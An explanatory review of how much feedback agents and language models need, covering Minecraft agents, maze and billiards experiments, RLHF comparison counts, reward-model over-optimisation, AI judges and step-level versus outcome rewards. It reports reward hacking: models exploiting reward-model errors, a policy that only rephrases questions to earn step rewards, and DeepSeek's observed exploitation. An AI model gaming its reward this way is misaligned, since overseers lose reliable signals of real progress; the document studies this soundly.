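OpenAI's VPT (2022), which the BASALT teams later built on, learned mostly from video. OpenAI recorded contractors' keystrokes and mouse movements as they played, and used the recordings to train a network to infer a player's actions from the picture alone. It used that network to label a large collection of online videos, then trained VPT to imitate the players in them. Finally, it trained VPT with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining the items needed to reach its goal.

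DreamerV3 (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to play Minecraft without any examples of human play. It learned a world model from its own experience and practised inside it, with a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones from the first log to the diamond. However, the researchers made blocks quicker to break than in the normal game. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned its world model from recordings of people playing and practised only in the model, so it took no steps in the game until its final test.

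| Agent | What it learned from | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Approval, 500 steps | About 10 minutes | Walked round a room |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of online video, then reward | About 2,000 hours of recorded play | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | Reward, 100 million steps (58 days of play) | None during training | Found diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded play with rewards marked in it | About 2,500 hours of recorded play | Found a diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute games |

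The tasks in the table differ too much to show which way of learning is faster. The table does show how much researchers can achieve without approval when a program can check for success. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a diamond is in the player's inventory. The list of milestones also contains human knowledge, but somebody had to write it only once, whereas a trainer has to teach each agent separately.

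### Giving both learners the same task

The maze experiments at Duke University control for much more. In the GUIDE study of 50 people, Zhang and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm with and without ten minutes of live feedback. The feedback helped in the mazes but made little difference in the modified Bowling game.

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on a reward that experts had written for the mazes. Agents received it for uncovering new areas while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once the target was visible. The researchers treated the result as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve, since ordinary participants did not have to give feedback that precise. The agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests came closer to this limit than the other participants' agents did.

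The feedback seems to have helped largely by making the agents explore. After two minutes, GUIDE's agents uncovered the maze faster than agents without feedback, but by the end of training both groups explored about equally well. A person knows immediately that exploring a maze helps, while a reward-driven agent has to discover this by chance.

*Pref-GUIDE* reused the same people's feedback to improve training after they leave. It found that people often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times, so a model trained to predict the ratings learns from contradictory examples. The paper therefore compared ratings only within five-second windows. Ten ratings in a row give 45 pairs, and the program counts a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range.

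With the 15 high-scoring trainers, this method beat GUIDE on all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in Find Treasure, because some people's feedback was too noisy. The researchers then had the 50 people's models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the votes. In both maze games, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on the experts' reward. So agents can learn more from human feedback than from a reward that seems to express the same knowledge, at least within an hour of training. But the feedback behind the votes took more than eight hours of human time per game, and an expert could probably have improved the written reward in less time.

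A trainer can also say how to improve an action. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, tested hints such as "more to the left" on simulated billiards, where the agent chooses a direction for each shot and earns a point for each shot that pockets a ball. A network φ learns to predict the hints and then corrects the agent's proposed action a in situation s repeatedly,

a ← a + φ(s, a),

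until the action hardly changes. The agent plays these corrected actions in every second game and learns from the game's reward in all of them. With 500 to 1,000 hints, it needed about a third fewer steps than an agent without help. To get the same saving from good-or-bad judgments took five times as many labels.

The table below also includes Deep TAMER's results from *CREW*, the other Duke study.

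| Method | Game | Did the agent also learn from the game's reward? | Result compared with learning from reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER in *CREW* | Modified Bowling | No | About 10 points out of 100 better, with selected trainers |
| Deep TAMER in *CREW* | Find Treasure | No | Learned faster |
| Deep TAMER in *CREW* | Hide-and-Seek | No | No better |
| GUIDE | Both maze games | Yes | Up to 30% higher success rate, or the same level in half the time |
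| *Pref-GUIDE* with voting | Both maze games | Yes | Better than with the experts' reward |
| CueLearner | Billiards | Yes | A third fewer steps |

The larger and better-documented gains come from methods that also used the game's reward. They show that human feedback speeds up reward-driven learning when rewards are rare, which is a weaker claim than that approval alone is faster. These gains are much smaller than the factor of 2,800 on Bowling. Halving the training time is useful, but the advantage of human feedback has been smaller when the reward-driven agent was stronger and the conditions were more alike.

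In these tests, programs, not people, gave CueLearner its hints. The billiards program was itself an agent trained on the game's reward, and the comparison doesn't count that training. Schiavi and colleagues used human feedback to train a walking robot to navigate, which makes it more plausible that people could give such hints.

### Which measure favours approval

Learning from approval works best when environment steps or waiting time are limited. Its clearest success is still the original one, Bowling, a game with few decisions and a late reward. Learning from reward needs no human time during training, and it reaches the best final scores when plenty of practice is available. It is also the safer choice for fast games and for long tasks whose milestones a program can check.

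The difference in cost is small for a single game. Fifteen minutes of training and ten of practice would cost about $13 at the average rate for AI trainers. In 2017, 50 million steps cost $25, though MEME's larger network would need more computing. A laboratory training agents on hundreds of games would have to pay a trainer for each one, while the reward-driven method needs only more machines.

It is uncertain how much of Deep TAMER's lead in steps would remain against a modern agent. Researchers could test this by training BBF or EfficientZero V2 on the original Bowling for 18,000 steps, with an encoder pretrained on random play, and comparing it with an approval-based agent that has the same network and amount of replay.

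## How many human judgments does a language model need?

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI trained language models to summarise and to follow instructions with tens of thousands of human judgments each, which probably took one thousand to a few thousand hours. In 2026, a Google DeepMind experiment matched the performance of a standard method with less than a tenth as many comparisons, but a model made the comparisons instead of people.

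### What a pretrained model can already do

Unlike an untrained Atari agent, which has learned nothing about its game, a language model has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It can therefore write helpful, rude or false answers before anyone has judged its answers. Human judgments mostly make some of these answers more likely than others, which takes far less information than teaching the model to write them.

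In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) improved the answers of Gemini Nano, a small Google model, without changing the model itself. Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on comparisons picked one. Picking one of 100 answers takes at most 6.6 bits of information per prompt. The chosen answers did better than Gemini Nano's ordinary ones, so the model could already write better answers than it usually did.

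Judgments about one kind of request also affect how a model responds to other kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and rankings. It learned to answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its feedback data. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model can hardly have contained more knowledge than the large one, so the training must have made it better at using the knowledge it had.

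Judges can't select an answer the model never produces. Dwaracherla and colleagues hope that a model will occasionally produce an idea no person would have had, and that people will recognise it, because rating an idea is easier than coming up with one. This works only if the judges can tell a brilliant idea from one that just looks brilliant.

### The counts since 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train models. People preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The models trained on comparisons also summarised news articles well without any judgments of news summaries. They wrote longer summaries, however, which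 explains about a third of the lead that a larger model trained on comparisons had over imitation.

Trained annotators take ten seconds to five minutes per pair, as quoted earlier, so 64,832 comparisons would take between 180 and 5,400 hours. At one minute each, they would take 1,080 hours, but that is probably too low because the judge has to read a whole post and two summaries.

For InstructGPT, 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 pairs if four was typical. If each ranking took four minutes and each demonstration took ten, the work took about 4,400 hours, or nearly three working weeks per contractor. Training an agent to play a single Atari game in 2017 took about five hours of human comparisons, but InstructGPT learned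 to handle many kinds of requests.

Later experiments have used similar numbers of comparisons, but with models as judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) generated 100,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used up to 300,000, and *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) used up to about 30,000.

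| Year | Study | Judgments | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | People |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | People |
| 2022 | Gao and colleagues | 100,000 comparisons | Model |
| 2024 | Dwaracherla and colleagues | About 40,000 comparisons | Model |
| 2026 | Asghari and colleagues | Up to 200,000 comparisons | Model |
| 2026 | Singhal and colleagues | Up to about 30,000 comparisons | Model |
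| 2026 | Aouad and colleagues | Up to 300,000 comparisons | Model |

The rows from 2024 onwards are research experiments, so they don't show how many human judgments companies now buy for the models they sell.

### What Jacob Hilton expected in 2022

Jacob Hilton, one of the three researchers behind the 100,000-comparison study, asked in 2022 how much human data it would eventually take to make AI systems do what people intend. He thought the answer should affect how researchers prepare. Experts can examine each judgment closely if only a few are needed, but if millions are needed, developers have to delegate the work, train the judges, and guard against careless or hostile ones.

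Hilton saw several reasons to expect the number of human judgments needed to fall. Larger pretrained models learn a given task from fewer examples, and models could do most of the reasoning about which answers are good for people. A sufficiently capable model might need hardly any data, because the instruction to do what people intend contains little information once the model understands it.

He also saw reasons why it might stay high. Reward carries little information per sample, and larger models may be able to make up for only some of that. Models will take on harder and more specialised tasks, where what people want is more complicated. Explaining the evaluation process to a model could save data but might also help the model exploit the process.

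There is some evidence for both sets of reasons. Models now do much of the judging, and the savings in the DeepMind experiments are large. But AI laboratories pay lawyers and doctors high hourly rates for their judgments, which is what one would expect if tasks are getting harder. Hilton estimated that projects at the time used thousands of hours of human feedback, which fits the figures above. Another researcher suggested aiming for a few hundred hours. Hilton thought developers might well be willing to spend more than 1% of their training costs on human feedback. For a model that costs $100 million to train, 1% would buy about 770,000 comparisons at $1.30 each.

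### What happens when a reward model has too little data

A reward model trained on few comparisons makes mistakes, and a language model trained to score highly learns to exploit them. At first the language model's answers improve, but later they get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

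The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The distance from the starting model is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the choice of answers has changed. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of this distance, the gold score followed

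R = d(α − β·d),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how fast the reward model's errors catch up. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. All the extra answers make the result worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

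Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Larger reward models improved faster, but they didn't clearly need fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues noted that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so the 2,000 threshold may not hold elsewhere.

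They also tested whether training a reward model on the same comparisons several times could make up for a lack of data. Four passes gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. Deep TAMER and PEBBLE saved human time by reusing old judgments, but reusing them did not help this reward model.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Smaller models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation,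 and may have made it worse.

### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then at most about σ√(2 ln m) better than the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the improvement can't exceed

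σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also proved that, with well-chosen pairs, an improvement of the same order is possible.

The logarithm and the square root together make the returns diminish very quickly. If K is large and p is 1, 600 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 37%. Raising it by another 37% would take about 35 billion comparisons.

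The formula also implies that K, which measures how far the language model moves, should grow in line with ln M. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons therefore justify choosing among roughly ten times as many answers. Moving less leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and moving further risks over-optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model judge between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models of three sizes on its answers and recorded the highest true reward each could reach on new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results show that returns diminish quickly, but the exact curve remains somewhat uncertain. The pattern also held, though less closely, when random errors changed a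 third of the labels.

The theory treats every answer's reward as independent, so a judgment about one answer gives no information about a similar one. It also assumes that earlier judgments don't affect which pairs people compare next. Learning from similar answers and using earlier judgments to choose the next pair are the main ways to reduce the number of human judgments needed, so the limit may not apply to methods that do both.

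### Asking where reward models disagree

According to Li and Yan, most projects as of 2025 still collected their comparisons once, using answers from a fixed version of the model, and then trained on them. Efficient exploration instead chooses each pair of answers by how informative the human judgment is likely to be.

As in the Atari and robot experiments, researchers look for pairs of answers on which several reward models, each trained from a different random start, make different predictions. Suppose ten models predict how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B. If all ten predict 50%, another verdict would improve them little. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but half the models must be badly wrong, and a verdict will help to show which. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so a program can search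 for pairs with high variance.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most disagreement is between "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a person's choice between them is informative.

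Looking for disagreement alone can waste questions, because the models may disagree about which of two bad answers is worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried double Thompson sampling, which picks a reward model at random, takes the answer that model scores highest, and then repeats this with another model. Both answers then have some chance of being the best. Seeking the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind this method. Comparing two random answers, the usual practice, worked worst. The gap between the methods was large, so having several reward models is not enough.

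Estimating uncertainty also helped the program recover from mistakes. For one prompt, the simulated judge preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. A program with a single reward model ended up wrongly ranking the second higher. The program that used double Thompson sampling also made this mistake at times, but its estimates remained uncertain, it kept learning about both answers, and it ranked them correctly after 40,000 comparisons.

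### Updating the language model as answers come in

The language model in the 2024 experiment stayed the same throughout, but Asghari and colleagues trained theirs after every 64 judgments. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small reward networks, which shared most of a larger network, predicted the verdict for every pair. The program selected the pair whose predictions varied most for judgment, updated the reward model, and used it to train Gemma. Later judgments therefore compared answers from the improved model. This avoided the problem the 2017 Atari agents had when all their comparisons came from the start of training.

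The program returned to choosing the pair with the most disagreement, even though double Thompson sampling had done better in 2024. A likely reason is that an improving language model produces fewer bad answers to waste questions on.

Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal for each answer,

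signal = p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted chance that the answer beats its partner and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, an answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its partner gets −0.2. If ε is 0.02, they get +0.22 and −0.18, so training encourages slightly more than it discourages. A lower learning rate also delayed the collapse, but at the cost of worse results.

They also tried training Gemma directly on the verdicts, without a reward model, but this was not competitive. With the reward model, their program could also train Gemma on many unjudged answers after each batch.

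| Study | Comparisons with the standard method | Comparisons with efficient exploration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 30,000 | About 3,000 | Measured |
| Asghari and colleagues | 200,000 | Fewer than 20,000 | Measured |
| Asghari and colleagues | 1 billion | 1 million | Extrapolated |

At one minute each, 20,000 comparisons would take about 330 hours, close to the few hundred hours suggested to Hilton as a target. The saving measured in 2026 comes partly from updating the language model continuously, so the saving from choosing the questions would be smaller when compared with a standard method that also updated continuously.

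The thousandfold saving in the last row is much less certain. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results, with win rate

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^−b

after n comparisons, where a and b are constants. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the curve for the standard method has to hold for 5,000 times as much data as anyone collected. Small errors in b matter a great deal over that distance. If a were 1,000 and b were 0.1, the method would reach a win rate of 87% at a billion comparisons. If b were 0.11, it would get there with about 280 million. A tenfold saving is therefore the best-supported figure, at least for this kind of simulated judge.

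### Asking only about some prompts

Efficient exploration chooses the best pair of answers for each prompt but still needs a judgment on every prompt, including those where the reward models already agree. In AERO, a method by Singhal and colleagues, the reward models label those prompts instead. A language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the one it scores highest. If nearly all the votes go to one answer, the reward models label a pair they are confident about. If the votes are spread out, an outside judge decides. The threshold changes with each batch, depending on how the disagreement is distributed.

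The reward models learn only from the outside judge's labels, because training on their own would make them more confident in their mistakes. The language model learns from both kinds of label. AERO also discards pairs for which the reward models predict nearly even odds, roughly between 29% and 71%, because even an expert's verdict on them would be mostly noise.

With the same number of outside judgments, AERO did better than three other methods on two small models. Its lead over SEA, an earlier efficient exploration method, was consistent but smaller than its lead over the others. AERO still relies on the reward models being right when they agree. If they all favor long answers, AERO won't collect outside judgments to check that preference.

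### Replacing people with AI judges

If an AI system gives every verdict, the human work happens earlier. Developers can train the judge on human comparisons. The simulated judges in both DeepMind studies were trained this way, so their verdicts depend on human judgments collected earlier. Developers can also write down principles and have a language model judge answers by them, which takes a small amount of very careful human work. In both cases, people still need to check the judge.

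Such judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The judge that Dwaracherla and colleagues trained picked the same answer as a person in 75.5% of held-out comparisons about helpfulness and 74.8% of those about harmlessness. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, the AI judge agreed with people slightly less often than the two people agreed with each other. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their hired judges 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. These tests used different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

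Even with equal agreement, a single AI judge may be worse for training than several people. The people's errors partly cancel out, but the AI judge may make the same mistake every time, and a language model trained on its verdicts will learn that mistake.

An AI judge can save nearly all the human time per label. Checking its average agreement with people takes only a few hundred human comparisons. If the true agreement rate is about 75%, 290 comparisons give an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. At a minute each, those comparisons take about five hours. With 50 comparisons, as in the test by Banerjee and colleagues, the margin of error is 12 points.

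However, an AI judge that agrees well with people about an untrained model's answers may agree with them much less once the model has learned to get high ratings from it. As with the Atari reward models, people therefore need to keep judging new answers during training, especially those the AI judge rates unusually highly.

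## Does judging each step teach faster than judging the result?

Language models have learned to solve maths problems with a tenth to a fifth as many training updates when a judge scored every step instead of only the final answer. But the judges in those experiments were also models, and the update counts don't include the work of creating them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2025 reasoning model R1 mainly by checking final answers.

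A written solution resembles an episode in a game. Each line is an action, and the final answer is right or wrong. Outcome feedback, also called outcome supervision, covers only the final answer, while step-level feedback, or process supervision, covers each line. Because the same solution can receive either kind, reasoning has become the largest test of whether stronger feedback speeds up learning.

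The studies are hard to compare because they often change three things at once: how dense the feedback is, how good the judge is, and whether the judge is a person. If step-level feedback teaches faster, that may simply be because its judge knew more.

### When people mark the steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison, on a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. One version of a 70-billion-parameter model learned only from final answers. It wrote many solutions, trained on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated this several times. Another learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written.

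The two versions gave the wrong answer about equally often, in 23.5% and 22.3% of the test problems, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of those from the answer-trained version contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% from the version that imitated people. In one solution with a mistake, the model worked out the right number of face masks after stating that there are two days in a day. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the 19.8% and 11.4% figures are rough.

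Uesato and colleagues used written solutions, which are demonstrations, but they also collected judgments. People marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. A reward model trained on these labels picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step, and the language model learned to imitate the chosen steps. This is approval-based learning, since no step got credit for what came later. The final error was 12.9%, compared with 12.7% when the reward model had learned only from whether answers were right or wrong.

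One likely reason for the tie is that the reward model trained on answers had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time but the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. The step-level reward model also started from the weights of the answer-trained one, so the two models were not fully independent.

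### 800,000 labels for a better judge

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used far more human feedback, about 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder collection. If checking each solution took three minutes, the work took about 3,750 hours, similar to the estimate for all of InstructGPT's feedback.

A reward model trained on these labels chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, and its choice was right for 78.2% of the problems. On newer exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

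These figures measure how well a reward model selects among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use the reward model to train the language model that wrote the solutions. Their results therefore show that step labels produce a better reward model, but not that a language model trained with it would learn faster.

The two reward models had also learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller, controlled experiment. They used the large reward model in place of the human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Labels for each step worked better than a single verdict per solution from the same judge, so the number of labels per solution mattered. The quality of the judge also mattered, since a single verdict from the large reward model worked better than an automatic check of the answer, which marks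 faulty reasoning as correct if it happens to reach the right answer.

The advantage of judging each step is easiest to see on hard problems. Suppose 95% of a model's solutions are wrong. A verdict of right or wrong on a whole solution is then so predictable that it provides only about 0.29 bits of information on average. If each solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, a label that also shows where the first mistake is provides about 3.4 bits, or 12 times as much.

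Lightman and colleagues also estimated that choosing which solutions to label made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. The most useful solutions to label were wrong ones that the current reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly.

Uesato and colleagues wrote that outcome feedback needed less labelling in the 2022 experiments, while Lightman and colleagues wrote that step-level feedback in those experiments got the same results with less data. Uesato and colleagues counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that people have to write, which is one to four for an answer and hundreds for a full solution. Lightman and colleagues presumably counted labelled solutions, and the step-level reward model had far fewer of those.

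### Rewarding progress

A program can judge a step without people by having a model finish the solution from that step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) notes that such methods still depend on knowing the right answers. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that automatic step rewards of this kind had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%.

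Setlur and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had been rewarding the wrong quantity. A step should earn the change it makes in the chance of success,

reward for a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it,

which is its advantage. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of solving a problem. It sets up the right equation, which raises the chance to 50%, restates the question, which changes nothing, and then makes an arithmetic slip, which lowers the chance to 10%. The rewards are +0.3, 0 and −0.4. If the final answer is wrong, outcome feedback discourages all three steps, including the good one.

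If a step were rewarded for the chance of success itself, rather than for the change in that chance, restating the question would earn 0.5. When the researchers tried this with a strong model's chances of success, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Like the agent that paced up and down the corridor collecting button presses, it earned reward without making progress.

The reward's effect also depends on whose chance of success it measures. If it measures the learner's own, the average update is exactly the same as with outcome rewards, because a standard reinforcement learning algorithm already estimates those advantages. The researchers therefore used a separate model, the prover. A prover that always fails or always succeeds, whatever point it starts from, can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

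One way to make a stronger prover is to give a model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% after a bad one:

| Attempts | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
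| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

Four attempts also worked best when the researchers used progress scores to guide a search for solutions. A judge who can rescue any bad start is a poor teacher by this measure, because the judge succeeds whether the step was good or bad.

Setlur and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, by adding the progress reward to the outcome reward. The models ended up more than 7 percentage points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and needed only a sixth to a fifth as many training iterations to match the accuracy outcome rewards alone achieved. The smaller Gemma model was the best prover for both, even though the models being trained soon surpassed it. In a toy problem with exact progress scores, adding the progress reward made training ten times as efficient.

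A count of training iterations leaves out the work of building the judge. A program has to generate 200 continuations to label a ten-step solution with 20 attempts per step. For a language model, this takes only computing time. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot generally can't do it, because it would have to return to the same situation repeatedly.

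### What checked answers achieved

The main evidence against needing to judge each step is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained a version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning. A program checked its final answers against known ones or ran its code against tests, then rewarded it for correct results and for using the required format. Its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's.

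For each question, the model wrote 16 answers with rewards r₁ to r₁₆. The algorithm, GRPO, then gave each answer the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four answers are right and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, whether it belongs to the key idea or to a detour. Credit assignment therefore relies on averaging over many answers, as it does for an agent in a game. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per update, or about 5.3 million over 10,400 updates, without anyone having to judge them. Some were tens of thousands of tokens long.

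This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. That happens to about 7% of groups when the success rate is 15.6%, and to 98% when it is one in a thousand. Pretraining had already made success common enough for R1-Zero to learn from outcomes, whereas the agent in the tree had a one-in-a-million chance of success. Step-level feedback should help most on problems that the model almost never solves.

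DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to prevent this would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, recounts that the DeepSeek researchers had tried step-level reward models early in the project. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

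The first objection, exploitation, is about the quality of the judge, not how often it gives feedback. The researchers rejected learned models of outcomes for the same reason. They used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because more training on them risked exploitation. R1 shows that sparse feedback from a reliable judge is enough when computing is plentiful. It doesn't show that sparse feedback is faster, since DeepSeek didn't report training a matching model on equally reliable step labels. Setlur and colleagues tested progress rewards on much smaller models, and it isn't clear that their gains would hold in a run as long as R1's.

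### A teacher that scores every token

Feedback can be denser still. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a solution and a teacher model scores each token. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compared this with reinforcement learning on outcomes. The reward for a token is

ln(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token).

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the reward is ln(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. If the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is +0.18. Because the student writes the text, the teacher's corrections cover the situations the student reaches, as in DAgger, which Thinking Machines Lab names as an inspiration.

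In one example, the student had to work out how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan. It treated this as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalised the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but not the final answer, which followed predictably from them.

The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so training credits each token only with its own score. They found that higher values didn't improve performance. This method is approval-based learning as defined at the start, with a model as the judge.

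In the most direct comparison, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on maths problems for 70 updates, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under ten updates. They reported that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less computing than reinforcement learning. Computing fell by more because distillation also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches.

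But reinforcement learning had to train the teacher first, so producing the student took about 80 updates in total, more than reinforcement learning alone. The experiment measures how fast a model can learn a known solution, not how fast it can find one. Thinking Machines Lab similarly describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to learning a strategy once it has been found.

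On-policy distillation can save a lot of computation when a good teacher is available. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of language models from China. One model started at 55.0% on the AIME 2024 maths exam. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Neither figure includes the time spent training the teacher. A student can also learn more from each problem when it has a teacher. In another test, a student model came close to its teacher's performance after 5,120 attempts at a single problem.

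*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends sparse outcome rewards for a model that can explore and find better behaviour, and dense scores from a teacher for passing that behaviour on to a smaller model.

Token scores can be unreliable too, because the teacher often has to judge text it would not have written itself. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports a lot of noise in these scores and attributes the improvement mainly to discouraging improbable tokens rather than to the teacher's guidance. A blog post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), summarises further research that found token scores brittle on long tasks.

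### A model as its own teacher

Several methods from 2026 work without a stronger teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the same model is both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the reference solution. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in it. The student can therefore learn even when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, whereas GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

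*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher feedback from the environment instead. If a program crashes, for instance, the model can read the error message and reassess its code. The paper reports that this method, SDPO, learned from fewer samples and in less time than GRPO on reasoning tasks, and that the advantage grew with model size. Larger models are presumably better at working out from an error message what they should have done.

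This comes close to separating the effect of denser feedback from the effect of the judge's ability, because teacher and student have the same weights. However, the teacher has extra information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, it is given a full solution, which is much more than a right-or-wrong verdict. Self-distillation also hasn't replaced outcome rewards. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) notes that recent methods for reasoning combine token scores with the reward for the whole answer.

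### A direct comparison from July 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) also used GSM8K, with a very small model of 0.5 billion parameters. A program based the reward on the final answer, the share of steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, or a mixture of the two. Every version trained for 580 updates with the same settings.

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy |
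|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
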